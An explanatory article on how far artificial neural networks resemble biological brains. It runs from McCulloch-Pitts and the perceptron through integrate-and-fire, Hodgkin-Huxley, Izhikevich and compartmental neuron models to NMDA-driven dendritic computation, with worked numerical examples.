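# Do neural networks resemble biological brains? Single-neuron models, function fitting and the limits of the analogy

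## Artificial units, living neurons and what resemblance can mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that combines many copies of one small calculation. Engineers call each copy a unit, or an artificial neuron because it derives from a simplified description of a nerve cell that two researchers published in 1943. Networks of these units now run chatbots, image generators and speech recognisers. A biological neural network is a population of living nerve cells that signal to one another, in a brain or elsewhere in the body. People who study the two disagree sharply about how much they have in common. Some of that disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it arises because "resemble" can mean at least four things.

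### The artificial unit

A unit receives a list of numbers, x. It multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products, adds one further number (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed function f:

y = f(w·x + b)

Here w·x is the sum of each input multiplied by its weight. A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

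Suppose a unit has inputs of 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0, weights of 0.8, −0.4 and 0.3, and a bias of −0.5. The products are 0.8, −0.2 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2. The bias lowers the total to 0.7, and ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so y = 0.7. If the second input rises to 3.0, its negative weight lowers the total to −0.3, and the unit outputs 0.

The function f must be nonlinear. Antikythera's *Learning* explains that a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum, so without a nonlinearity many layers of units could do no more than a single layer. The same text traces ReLU to the fact that nerve cells can fire or stay silent but cannot fire a negative number of times.

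Units that operate in parallel form a layer. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* defines a network as a series of nested functions, f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))), where each fᵢ is a layer. The number of layers, n, is the network's depth, which gives "deep" learning its name.

Training sets the weights automatically. Suppose the right answer for the first set of inputs above was 1.0. The unit gave 0.7, so its squared error is 0.09. Calculus shows whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce that error, and one modest adjustment changes the weights to 0.86, −0.37 and 0.42 and the bias to −0.44. The unit now returns 1.075, and the squared error has dropped to about 0.006. Training repeats this step over many examples. In a deep network it relies on backpropagation, an algorithm that computes how much each weight contributed to the error. In most networks, the weights stay fixed after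 training, while the network is in use.

### The living neuron

A neuron in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, is a cell with a nucleus, DNA and a metabolism. It receives most of its inputs on its dendrites, which form a branching tree that grows from the cell body. A single thin fibre, the axon, carries its output away and branches at the far end. These branches meet other cells at synapses, which usually have a narrow gap. The axon's ending releases molecules called neurotransmitters into the gap, and they bind to receptors on the receiving cell, shifting the voltage across its membrane. Excitatory synapses push the voltage towards a threshold, and inhibitory synapses oppose this change. When the voltage crosses the threshold, the cell sends a spike, a brief all-or-none pulse, down its own axon.

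Spikes are much alike, so neurons convey much of their information through how often and when they fire. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) describes a maggot neuron, with 130 inputs and 200 outputs, that fires faster the further the body stretches. The artificial unit is most realistic here, because its output y can be read as a firing rate. This reading ignores the timing of individual spikes. It also leaves out neuromodulators, slower signalling molecules that spread widely and change how whole regions respond over seconds to minutes.

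The usual human counts, which Quanta Magazine repeats, are 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, or just under 1,200 connections per neuron on average. About 16 billion of the neurons are in the cortex, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. The total neuron count is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the 86 billion to a study of four male brains and calculated that four brains support only a range of 73 to 99 billion for the average. A later study used the same counting method on five elderly women and found 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for the gap.

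### From nerve cell to perceptron

The artificial unit began as a logical model of the neuron. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) made five assumptions about neurons. A neuron either fires or does not. It fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active at nearly the same moment, regardless of the cell's earlier activity or where on the cell those synapses lie. The only significant delay is at the synapse. One active inhibitory synapse prevents firing. The wiring does not change over time.

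On these terms the firing of a neuron works like a statement that is either true or false, and a net of neurons works like a compound statement. Their worked example is an illusion in which a cold object feels warm if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if it stays there. In their net of a few neurons, the "warm" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. The "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor was active at both of the last two steps. They also proved that letting an inhibitory synapse raise the threshold by one, instead of imposing a veto, changes only the timing. With that change their neuron is the modern formula, with weights of +1 and −1, a bias equal to minus the threshold, and an f that jumps from 0 to 1.

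McCulloch and Pitts knew that real neurons change with use. They argued that a fictitious net with fixed connections could always reproduce the behaviour of a net that learns, but added that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation."

The psychologist Donald Hebb added an account of learning in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). He assumed that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, some growth or metabolic change makes the first more effective at firing the second. He favoured growth of the contact at the synapse as the physical mechanism, but conceded that there was no direct evidence for it. He was also wary of the mathematical work of McCulloch, Pitts and others, which he said had so far had to "simplify the psychological problem almost out of existence", though he expected that it might become a powerful ally.

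Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, brought the two lines together and credited Hebb as a main influence. The perceptron was a "hypothetical nervous system, or machine". Sensory points on an artificial retina sent impulses through largely random connections to association units, each of which fired if excitation minus inhibition reached its threshold. Units that had been active gained strength, so the same stimulus would tend to produce the same response the next time. Rosenblatt thought that the earlier logical nets could never account for biological intelligence, partly because they needed exact wiring and synchronisation. He also meant the perceptron to show properties of intelligent systems in general, without getting into the details of particular organisms. It was both a theory of the brain and a design for a machine, and the paper appeared in a psychology journal.

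The two purposes then drifted apart, although engineering still drew on ideas from neuroscience. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that John von Neumann's 1945 plan for the digital computer cited a single work, the McCulloch and Pitts paper. Image-recognition networks that build from edges to shapes to objects follow, in simplified form, what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the visual cortex of cats. Backpropagation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularised in 1986, did not come directly from neuroscience, and the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, mostly didn't either. Unlike a brain, a transformer has no internal dynamics that unfold over time.

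### Four senses of "resemble"

The claim that a network resembles a brain may mean that it has the same parts, with units that do what neurons do and that are comparably varied and wired. It may mean that the network learns as a brain does, with weights changing by the rules that change synapses and in response to similar experience. It may mean that the two have similar internal representations, which researchers test by giving both the same pictures or sentences, recording the activity in each, and checking whether one pattern of activity predicts the other. Or it may mean that the network behaves like a person, giving the same answers and ideally making the same mistakes.

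A network can resemble the brain in one of these ways without resembling it in the others. Networks of spiking units have more realistic parts than ordinary networks, but *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) reports that they often do worse at predicting neural responses or behaviour. Ordinary networks have crude parts and are trained in a way very unlike how brains learn, yet some of them predict brain activity well. In The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?*, Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist at MIT, says she finds that match astonishing because nothing in the training required it.

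Feather and colleagues treat similar behaviour, similar representations and biological plausibility as separate goals. They sort them using a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished between the problem a system solves (the computational level), the representations and steps it uses (the algorithmic level) and the physical parts that carry them out (the implementation level). Matching behaviour is evidence about the computational level, and matching representations is evidence about the algorithmic level. Neither provides much evidence about implementation, which includes dendrites and ion channels.

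### Same outputs, different causes

Let f be the step that turns an input into an internal representation and g the step that turns the representation into behaviour. If two systems behave differently, then f or g must differ between them, but systems can also behave identically when f and g differ. For example, if one system doubles a number and then adds 2, and another adds 1 and then doubles, both return 2x + 2 for every x, but their intermediate values agree only when x is 1. McCulloch and Pitts had noticed that, for any behaviour their logic could express, an indefinite number of differently wired nerve nets would produce it. A scientist who heard only reports of "warm" and "cold" could not work out which net had produced them.

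The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes this difference with two terms from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). A simulation is a model that matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. An emulation also matches the outputs, but it does so because the processes inside it work as they do in the original, down to a level of biological detail that its builders choose.

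Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. It might imitate the author's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent something plausible, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

Under this definition, whether a model is an emulation depends on the chosen level. A model that tracked only the firing rate of every neuron could be an emulation at the level of rates but only a simulation at the level of ion channels. An emulation can also be inaccurate, and Zanichelli and colleagues treat accuracy as something to measure separately. They place ordinary artificial networks, which have a single type of unit, no spikes and no concept of time, at or near the simulation end of their scales.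 The opposite end requires a complete and verified wiring diagram, neurons with several internal compartments, and connections that grow and disappear.

A network whose internal activity corresponds to recordings from a brain is hard to classify in these terms. "Simulation" is too weak a word, because the similarity extends beyond outputs. But two systems can pass through corresponding states for different reasons, so the correspondence doesn't show that they share a mechanism.

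### Where neuroscientists stand

Quanta Magazine interviewed several scientists about the comparison in April 2025. Matthew Cobb, a historian of science at the University of Manchester, called the McCulloch and Pitts framework "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems are wired. Tomaso Poggio of MIT, one of the founders of computational neuroscience, called artificial neurons "caricatures of biological neurons". Mac Shine, a systems neurobiologist at the University of Sydney, said of neuromodulators that "you would have no idea where to put that in a neural network."

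Jenelle Feather, first author of the NeuroAI Turing test paper, said that today's networks, despite their differences from the brain, are much more similar to parts of it than any earlier models were. Ev Fedorenko, who studies language and the brain at MIT, cited her group's findings that different networks develop activity similar to one another's and to the brain's, and that networks and people process sentences in similar ways.

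These views are mostly compatible, because Cobb and Poggio are talking about parts and wiring, Fedorenko mainly about representations, and Feather is making a comparison with older models, which were poor. The dispute is over whether the missing biology matters for what people want to explain. Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind told The Transmitter that, so long as a network's design is decent, its data and training shape its representations much more than the design does. If that is right, a theory of language processing may need only a very simplified model of a neuron. Shine suspects that the omissions matter more, and thinks it more sensible to treat neural networks as "a really different information-processing object", interesting in its own right.

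## Mathematical models of a single neuron

The weighted sum inside an artificial unit is the simplest of a long series of neuron models. More realistic models add features of living cells, such as a voltage that changes over time, a mechanism for the spike, or a branching shape. Modellers can also derive the unit from a realistic model by removing these features.

### A leaky capacitor with a threshold

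A neuron's membrane is a fatty film 3 to 4 nanometres thick with salty fluid on both sides. Few charged particles can cross the film itself, so it stores charge as a capacitor does. It also leaks, because protein pores called ion channels let some charge through. *Model Neurons I* (Dayan and Abbott, 2000) gives typical whole-cell values of 0.1 to 1 nanofarad for the capacitance C and 10 to 100 megaohms for the resistance R. The product RC is the membrane time constant, τ, which usually falls between 10 and 100 milliseconds and sets how quickly the voltage across the membrane can change.

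Any current I that enters the cell must either charge the membrane or leak out through it. If V is the voltage inside the cell and E is its resting value, this gives

τ dV/dt = −(V − E) + R·I

The term −(V − E) is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest. R·I is the drive, the height above rest that the voltage would eventually reach if the current stayed on. Louis Lapicque proposed the basic model in 1907. Adding a rule that records a spike and resets V to a lower value when V reaches a threshold gives the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. This model does not describe the spike itself. Because spikes are so alike, Neuronal Dynamics' *Integrate-And-Fire Models* treats each one only as an event at a moment in time.

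Take a cell that rests at −70 mV, fires at −50 mV, resets to −70 mV and has a time constant of 20 ms. Under a steady drive of D millivolts the voltage climbs from −70 towards −70 + D, quickly at first and then more slowly, and it reaches the threshold after a time

T = τ ln( D / (D − 20) )

The firing rate is 1/T. With a drive of exactly 20 mV, the voltage approaches −50 mV but never reaches it, so the cell does not fire.

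| Steady drive | Time between spikes | Spikes per second | Straight-line approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mV | no spikes | 0 | 0 |
| 25 mV | 32.2 ms | 31 | 12.5 |
| 30 mV | 22.0 ms | 46 | 25 |
| 40 mV | 13.9 ms | 72 | 50 |
| 100 mV | 4.5 ms | 224 | 200 |

The last column uses a formula that Dayan and Abbott derive for strong currents. For this cell it is (D − 20)/(20τ), or zero for any drive below 20 mV. This is the rectified linear function (ReLU) used in artificial networks, with the threshold acting as a negative bias. The exact curve is close to this approximation, but it rises almost vertically from zero before straightening out. For strong drives it runs parallel to the approximation, about 25 spikes a second above it.

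Dayan and Abbott compare the model with a recording from a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell type in the cortex, in a cat's visual cortex. With suitable parameters, the model agrees fairly well with the firing rate calculated from the interval between the cell's first two spikes. The real cell then slows down even though the current has not changed, an effect called spike-rate adaptation. The model can match the slower rate too, but only with different parameters. To reproduce both rates with one set of parameters, modellers add a potassium current that grows by a fixed amount at each spike and then fades. They can also add a refractory period, a short pause after each spike. With a pause of 4 ms, the cell in the table could never exceed 250 spikes a second.

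The model also fires too regularly, according to *integrate and fire*, an NYU course handout. Given a steady current, it fires at regular intervals, whereas neurons in the cortex of a living animal fire at very irregular intervals. Adding a lot of noisy input only partly fixes this.

### How a spiking neuron becomes an artificial unit

If the neuron has no leak, its firing rate matches ReLU exactly in the long run. Suppose that at each discrete time step a neuron adds its weighted input and bias to a running total v, and that whenever v reaches 1 it fires and subtracts 1 from v. The artificial unit in the earlier example had a weighted sum plus bias of 0.7. If the spiking neuron receives 0.7 at every step, v goes to 0.7, then 1.4 (a spike, leaving 0.4), then 1.1 (a spike, leaving 0.1), then 0.8, and so on. After ten steps the neuron has fired seven times, a rate of 0.7 spikes per step, which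 equals the ReLU output. If the sum is negative, v never reaches 1 and the rate is 0, as in ReLU.

*Error Amplification Limits ANN-to-SNN Conversion in Continuous Control* (2026) gives the general version. Averaging the update rule over T steps yields

average output = w · (average input) + b + (v₀ − v_T)/T

where v₀ and v_T are the totals at the start and the end. As long as v stays between zero and the threshold, the last term shrinks towards nothing as T grows. The way the neuron resets matters here. A neuron that dropped to 0 after each spike, instead of subtracting 1, would fire at every other step in the example and report 0.5. *Theory and Tools for the Conversion of Analog to Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) derives a change to the reset that removes this kind of bias.

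Engineers use the equivalence to convert trained artificial networks into spiking ones. *Going Deeper in Spiking Neural Networks* (2018) states that the equivalence requires a spiking neuron with no leak and no refractory period. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) had already argued that rectifying units model biological neurons better than the S-shaped functions then in use, and that they train as well or better.

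So the artificial unit is a spiking neuron in a limiting case. Reaching that limit takes four assumptions, and each one discards something.

One assumption is that the rate of spikes matters and their timing does not. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) cites evidence that cortical neurons can reproduce their spike times reliably when the same stimulus is repeated, so timing could serve as a signal.

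The input must also stay steady long enough to average the neuron's firing over time. In the example, ten steps gave the right answer, but after five steps the neuron had fired three times, for a rate of 0.6. A cell that has to respond within a few spikes can convey only a coarse number. A real neuron's voltage and adaptation currents also depend on its recent past, while the output of a unit in a feedforward network depends only on its present input.

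Another simplification is the assumption that inputs add. A synapse opens channels, and the current through them depends on the voltage at that moment. For example, suppose a cell has a leak conductance of 1 (in arbitrary units) and rests at −70 mV. An excitatory synapse with a conductance of 0.4, whose current pulls the voltage towards 0 mV, raises it by 20 mV, to −50 mV. An inhibitory synapse with a conductance of 1 that pulls towards −70 mV has no effect on the voltage alone, because the cell is already there. When both synapses are open, however, the rise is under 12 mV. No single weight can describe this inhibitory effect, which neuroscientists call shunting, because it depends on the cell's other inputs.

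The last assumption is that the cell has no shape, so every input arrives at the same place. *The Spike Response Model* describes this as one of two simplifications that separate even an integrate-and-fire neuron from a detailed model. The other is that a threshold replaces the mechanism that produces the spike.

### The Hodgkin-Huxley equations

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley of the University of Cambridge worked out that machinery in the giant axon of the squid. They used a voltage clamp, a circuit that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage and measures the current that this takes. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current*, described the total current through a patch of membrane as a sum of four parts. In modern notation,

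I = C dV/dt + g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) + g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) + g_L (V − E_L)

C dV/dt is the current that charges the membrane, as in the integrate-and-fire model. Each of the other terms is a conductance (the inverse of a resistance) multiplied by the difference between the membrane voltage and the voltage at which that current would stop. On today's voltage scale, that voltage is −77 mV for potassium and 50 mV for sodium, according to teaching notes from EPFL in Lausanne. Open potassium channels therefore pull the membrane voltage down, and open sodium channels pull it up. The g_L term is a leak with constant conductance, and it is the only one of the three ionic currents in the integrate-and-fire model.

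The variables n, m and h, which run from 0 to 1, describe how far the channels are open. The constant g_K is the potassium conductance with every channel open, and n⁴ is the fraction actually open. The variable n obeys

dn/dt = α(V)(1 − n) − β(V) n

Here α is the rate at which closed gates open and β is the rate at which open gates close, and both depend on the voltage. The equations for m and h have the same form but with their own rates. A rise in voltage quickly increases m, which opens the sodium channels, and more slowly lowers h, which shuts them again. In one axon, raising the voltage by 109 mV increased n from 0.315 to 0.961. Because the potassium conductance is proportional to n⁴, it grew 86-fold.

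These equations produce spikes without a threshold rule. A large enough rise in voltage opens sodium channels, and the sodium that flows in raises the voltage further, which opens more channels. This feedback drives the voltage towards 50 mV. Then h falls, n rises, and the outflow of potassium brings the voltage back down. The membrane is hard to excite until h and n have recovered, so the model also produces the refractory period.

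Much of the Hodgkin-Huxley model is curve fitting. Potassium conductance rises with a delay but falls without one, and the fourth power of a simple exponential reproduces both. Hodgkin and Huxley remarked that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better but was not worth the added complication. They suggested a physical interpretation, in which potassium crosses the membrane only where four particles are in position, but warned that it was "unlikely to provide a correct picture of the membrane". According to *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, none of their papers refers to ion channels. Their interpretation nonetheless turned out to be close. Dayan and Abbott note that the channel responsible for this conductance consists of four identical subunits, all of which apparently have to change shape before it opens.

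Hodgkin and Huxley tested their model on behaviour it had not been fitted to. They set the rates from experiments that clamped the voltage, then used the equations to calculate how the voltage would change when it was free to vary. According to Sterratt's textbook, this took three weeks on a hand-operated calculator. The equations reproduced the spike and its travel along the axon. Researchers have since found many more types of channel, and they still model them in much the same way, by clamping the voltage and fitting equations to the currents.

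### Izhikevich's shortcut

Four coupled equations per cell are a lot to compute in a large simulation. Eugene Izhikevich published a cheaper model in 2003, with two equations and a reset:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

if v ≥ 30 mV, set v to c and add d to u

Here v is the voltage in millivolts, and u is a slow recovery current that opposes it. The parameter a sets how slow u is, b sets how strongly u follows the voltage, c is the voltage after a spike, and d is the jump in u that each spike causes. With b at 0.2, a common choice, the cell rests at −70 mV. A sudden push beyond about −55 mV sets off a spike, because from there the squared term outgrows the terms that oppose it. The equation therefore produces the upswing of the spike, and only the downswing is imposed by a rule.

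Changing a, b, c and d turns the same two equations into a cell that fires steadily, one that fires in bursts, or one whose firing slows down. In *Single-Entity Spiking Neuron Models*, Parepko, Shulepin and Nasybullin (2026) report that the model can produce every firing pattern in their comparison, while the plain leaky integrate-and-fire neuron can produce two. The model can imitate a bursting cell, but because u does not correspond to any particular channel, it cannot predict what a drug that blocks one kind of potassium channel would do to that cell. Parepko and colleagues call integrate-and-fire models "biophysically meaningless" and do not recommend them for biological simulation, whereas Dayan and Abbott call them extremely useful. Dayan and Abbott's view is reasonable for a theorist studying how a large population of cells behaves, but not for a pharmacologist.

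### Cables and compartments

All the models so far are point neurons, with one voltage for the whole cell. In a real dendrite, the voltage differs from place to place. Dayan and Abbott calculate that a stretch of dendrite 100 micrometres long and 2 micrometres in radius has a resistance of about 8 megaohms, so a current of 1 nanoampere along it requires a voltage difference of about 8 millivolts between its ends.

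Wilfrid Rall, at the US National Institutes of Health, worked out what this means for dendrites from the late 1950s onwards. He treated a dendrite as a leaky electrical cable, the approach that Hodgkin and Huxley had taken to the spike travelling down the axon. If more current flows into a short piece of cable than flows out of its far end, the difference must cross the membrane. For a dendrite with only a leak, and with V measured from rest, that gives

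λ² ∂²V/∂x² = τ ∂V/∂t + V

where x is the distance along the dendrite. The length constant λ equals √(a·r_m / 2r_L), where a is the radius, r_m the resistance of a unit area of membrane and r_L the resistivity of the fluid inside. With Dayan and Abbott's typical values, λ is about 1 mm for a radius of 2 micrometres and half that for a radius of 0.5 micrometres. A steady voltage in a long cable falls to 37 per cent over each length constant. Brief signals fade faster, because they have to charge the membrane along the way. Cable theory thus explains why an input far out on the tree reaches the cell body smaller, later and more spread out than the same input close by.

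Rall also found that the whole tree behaves like one unbranched cylinder if all its tips are the same electrical distance from the cell body and, at every branch point, the parent's diameter to the power 3/2 equals the sum of the daughters' diameters, each raised to the same power. Real trees only approximate these conditions, and the result assumes that the membrane is passive.

Once dendrites have voltage-dependent channels of their own, nobody can solve the equations by hand. Rall's answer was the compartmental model. It cuts the cell into short pieces, treats each piece as a point neuron with its own voltage and channels, and joins neighbours through resistors. The voltage in piece j obeys

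C dV_j/dt = −(channel currents in j) + (V_j−1 − V_j)/R + (V_j+1 − V_j)/R

where R is now the resistance between neighbouring pieces. The shorter the pieces, the closer the result comes to the cable equation. A modeller can use thousands of compartments or very few. Naud, Bathellier and Gerstner (2014), in *Spike-timing prediction in cortical neurons with active dendrites*, gave a pyramidal cell just two, one for the cell body and one for its main dendrite. They tested it on recordings in which experimenters had injected noisy current at both places, and concluded that it could predict the cell's spike times.

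### A detailed model of one cortical cell

The best-known detailed model of a cortical neuron describes the thick-tufted pyramidal cell of layer 5, one of the six layers of the cortex. The cell has a long apical dendrite that reaches up to the surface of the cortex and ends in a tuft of branches, and shorter basal dendrites that spread out around the cell body. It sends the cortex's output to the brainstem, the spinal cord and other distant targets.

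The neuron's ordinary sodium spikes start near the cell body, but a much longer calcium spike, of nearly 40 ms, can start in the upper part of the apical dendrite. When a sodium spike travels back up the dendrite and reaches this region within a few milliseconds of fresh input, the two together can set off a calcium spike, which makes the cell body fire a short burst. Earlier models had reproduced either the steady firing of the cell body or the calcium spike, but not both.

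Hay, Hill and colleagues (2011), in *Models of Neocortical Layer 5b Pyramidal Cells*, aimed to capture both together. They divided the traced shape of a real cell from a 36-day-old rat into about 200 compartments, none longer than 20 micrometres. They gave it ten active currents in the style of Hodgkin and Huxley, plus a leak current. Two of the active currents carry sodium, two carry calcium, five carry potassium, and one, I_h, carries a mixture of ions. The speed and voltage dependence of each came from published experiments. They made calcium channels 10 or 100 times denser, depending on the type, in a "hot" zone 685 to 885 micrometres from the cell body.

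Nobody can count every channel of each type in each part of a living cell, so Hay and colleagues tuned 22 free parameters, most of them channel densities, until the model behaved like recorded cells. For steady firing they used recordings from 11 cells in slices of rat brain, each given two-second steps of current at the cell body. For the calcium spike they used published measurements and recordings from five more cells. They summarized these data as 20 features, such as the firing rate, the delay before the first spike and the width of the calcium spike, each with a mean and a standard deviation.

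An evolutionary algorithm tuned the parameters. It simulated 1,000 candidate sets, scored each by how many standard deviations its features lay from the recorded means, and generated new candidates from the best. It repeated this for 500 generations, which took two to five days on hundreds of processor cores. Hay and colleagues accepted models whose features lay within two or three standard deviations of those means.

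Tuning the model to the calcium spike alone gave 899 acceptable models, but the one shown fired too slowly when a steady current entered the cell body. Tuning to steady firing alone gave 52, and in the one shown the dendrite could not produce a calcium spike however strongly it was stimulated. A much larger search on all 20 features at once failed. Taking the dendritic settings from the best of the 899 and retuning the rest produced four models that reproduced both behaviours tolerably well. Even the best of these spaced the spikes in its burst 15 ms apart, against a recorded mean of 9.9 ms. Hay and colleagues accepted this because they had seen such a value in the recordings.

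In the finished model, voltage weakens as it spreads towards the cell body, as cable theory predicts. In one of the versions tuned to the calcium spike, a simulated synaptic input 620 micrometres from the cell body raised the voltage by 14 mV at the input site but by only 2.5 mV at the cell body. The model starts its spikes at the cell body, although in real cells they begin in the axon. It also leaves out the dendritic spikes that depend on NMDA receptors, because there were too few data on them.

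### Testing the model, and why many settings fit

Matching the data used to tune a model is a weak test, so Hay and colleagues also tried a stimulus they had not used in tuning, a train of five brief pulses at the cell body. In real cells, spikes that follow one another fast enough set off a calcium spike in the dendrite. The critical frequency ranges from 50 to 200 spikes a second across cells and averages about 100. The model produced no calcium spike at 70 spikes a second but did at 120, with the switch at around 100. Hodgkin and Huxley had the same kind of evidence for their equations, but this test covers only one new stimulus, and the critical frequency it checks varies fourfold between cells.

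The model worked less well for other cells. Hay and colleagues put the same channel densities into the traced shape of a similar cell. The model still reproduced steady firing, but a single brief pulse at the cell body now wrongly set off a calcium spike. In a third cell, whose main branch point lay much closer to the cell body, even steady firing was wrong. Retuning corrected the steady firing, but the search for a working calcium spike did not converge. The densities are therefore specific to one cell's shape. Researchers still use the model to represent rat layer 5 cells in general, as *Predicting neural responses to intra- and extra-cranial electric brain stimulation* did in December 2025.

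The 899 successful settings also raise the problem that different parameters can produce similar firing, which happens even in the integrate-and-fire model. The cell in the table above fires 46 times a second at a drive of 30 mV. A cell with a threshold 15 mV above rest instead of 20, and a time constant of 31.7 ms instead of 20, also fires 46 times a second at that drive. At 40 mV the first cell fires 72 times a second and the second 67, a difference an experimenter could easily attribute to variation between cells. Identifying the parameters therefore requires recordings with stimuli that distinguish the two cells, such as a weak drive of 18 mV, at which the cell with the higher threshold is silent and the other fires about 18 times a second.

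Such differences can go unnoticed in many more ways in detailed models, because channels can compensate for one another. In the models that Hay and colleagues tuned to the calcium spike, the acceptable densities of several potassium and calcium currents in the apical dendrite extended down to zero, which suggests that some combination of other channels could replace them. Sodium density in that dendrite had to lie between about 101 and 134 picosiemens per square micrometre, but when they ignored the calcium spike, anything from 52 to 200 was acceptable. Steady firing at the cell body provides little information about the dendrites, so no amount of data on it would have determined their channel densities.

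Hay and colleagues cite experiments in which real neurons with quite different mixtures of channels fire in similar ways, so a search that returned only one mixture would also be misleading. But because several mixtures can fit the same recordings, modellers can disagree about the same kind of cell. *Computational Modeling of Genetic Contributions to Excitability and Neural Coding* compares Hay's model of the layer 5 pyramidal cell with Almog's, in which sodium and calcium channels become steadily sparser with distance from the cell body and there is no hot zone. *Spatially targeted inhibitory rhythms differentially affect neuronal integration*, from March 2026, uses the same ten currents as Hay but puts seven of them in the basal dendrites, where Hay has only I_h.

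More recordings of the same sort will not settle which of these is right. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that, for whole brains as well as single cells, passive recordings are often not enough to determine a model's parameters, and researchers need to intervene in the system and see how it responds.

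## What a neuron's dendrites compute

An artificial unit adds up its weighted inputs regardless of where they arrive. In a dendrite, the effect of one synapse depends on which other synapses have been active, how recently, and how near they are.

Some of this follows from simple electricity. In the earlier example, a cell has a leak conductance of 1 and a resting voltage of −70 mV, and an excitatory synapse with a conductance of 0.4 raises its voltage by 20 mV. If a second identical synapse opens at the same spot, the total rise is 31 mV rather than 40. The current through an excitatory synapse shrinks as the voltage nears 0 mV, so each synapse reduces the other's effect. This is called sublinear summation, and it is strongest between neighbours on a thin branch, where a small current changes the local voltage a lot. Dendrites can also respond to two inputs with more than the sum of the separate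 responses. In the cortex, this superlinear effect depends largely on one kind of receptor.

### The NMDA receptor, step by step

Most excitatory synapses in the cortex release glutamate, which acts on two main types of receptor. AMPA receptors open quickly and close within a few milliseconds, while NMDA receptors act for much longer. *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues, 2020) models synapses in which the AMPA conductance decays with a time constant of 1.8 ms and the NMDA conductance with one of 35 ms.

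When glutamate binds to an NMDA receptor in a resting cell, the channel opens but almost nothing passes, because the negative voltage inside the cell draws a magnesium ion from the surrounding fluid into the pore and blocks it. AMPA receptors at this synapse and its neighbours let in current that makes the local voltage less negative (depolarises it). Magnesium then leaves some of the pores, and sodium and calcium flow in. This depolarises the branch further, which clears more pores, including those at neighbouring synapses that already have glutamate bound. Neuroscientists call such a self-reinforcing current regenerative. If enough synapses are active, the branch produces an NMDA spike, a plateau of raised voltage that can last for tens of milliseconds. The spike stays mostly within the branch because channels without glutamate cannot open, and it ends as glutamate comes off the receptors.

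A common formula for the fraction of channels free of magnesium is

fraction = 1 / (1 + 0.28 e^(−0.077V))

Here V is the local voltage in millivolts, the magnesium outside the cell is at 1 millimolar, and 0.077 is the steepness that Gidon and colleagues used. Multiplying the fraction by the distance from 0 mV gives the relative current:

| Local voltage | NMDA channels unblocked | NMDA current | AMPA current |
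|---|---|---|---|
| −70 mV | 1.6% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| −60 mV | 3.4% | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| −50 mV | 7% | 3.1 | 0.71 |
| −40 mV | 14% | 5.0 | 0.57 |
| −30 mV | 26% | 7.0 | 0.43 |
| −20 mV | 43% | 7.7 | 0.29 |
| −10 mV | 62% | 5.6 | 0.14 |

The NMDA and AMPA currents are given relative to their values at −70 mV. As the voltage rises to about −20 mV, the NMDA current grows while the AMPA current shrinks. So a weak group of inputs adds up almost normally, a stronger group sets off the regenerative NMDA current, and a very strong group saturates the branch's response. The response is therefore an S-shaped function of input strength, much like the sigmoid functions that artificial networks used before ReLU.

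### The neuron as a two-layer network

If each branch applies its own S-shaped function, the cell as a whole begins to look like a small network. Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, tested this on a detailed compartmental model of a pyramidal cell from CA1, a region of the hippocampus. They activated dozens of synapses at high frequency in different arrangements across the apical dendrites, recorded how fast the model fired, and found that a simple formula predicted the rate. In outline,

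firing rate = g( Σ_j a_j · s( Σ_i w_ij x_i ) )

The inner sum adds the inputs x_i on branch j, each with its own weight. The S-shaped function s turns that sum into the branch's output. The outer sum adds the outputs of several dozen thin branches, weighted by a_j, and g is the final threshold at the cell body. The whole expression is the formula for an artificial network with one hidden layer.

This result comes from comparing one model with another, and Poirazi and colleagues limited their conclusion to the case where a cell signals through its average firing rate. But physiologists can test the formula in real cells. It predicts that two inputs should interact if they are on the same branch and simply add if they are on different branches.

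Alon Polsky, Bartlett Mel and Jackie Schiller tested this in 2004 in slices of cortex from young rats. They filled layer 5 pyramidal cells with a dye that brightens when calcium enters, so they could see the few micrometres of dendrite that each stimulating electrode activated. They placed two electrodes beside thin branches, stimulated through each alone and then both together, and recorded the voltage at the cell body. When the electrodes were 20 to 40 micrometres apart on one branch, the responses to weak inputs added linearly. Once the voltage at the cell body passed a threshold of about 3.3 mV, the combined response jumped to roughly 2.6 times the sum of the separate ones. Very strong inputs produced a combined response smaller than that sum. Inputs to different branches added almost exactly over most of the range.

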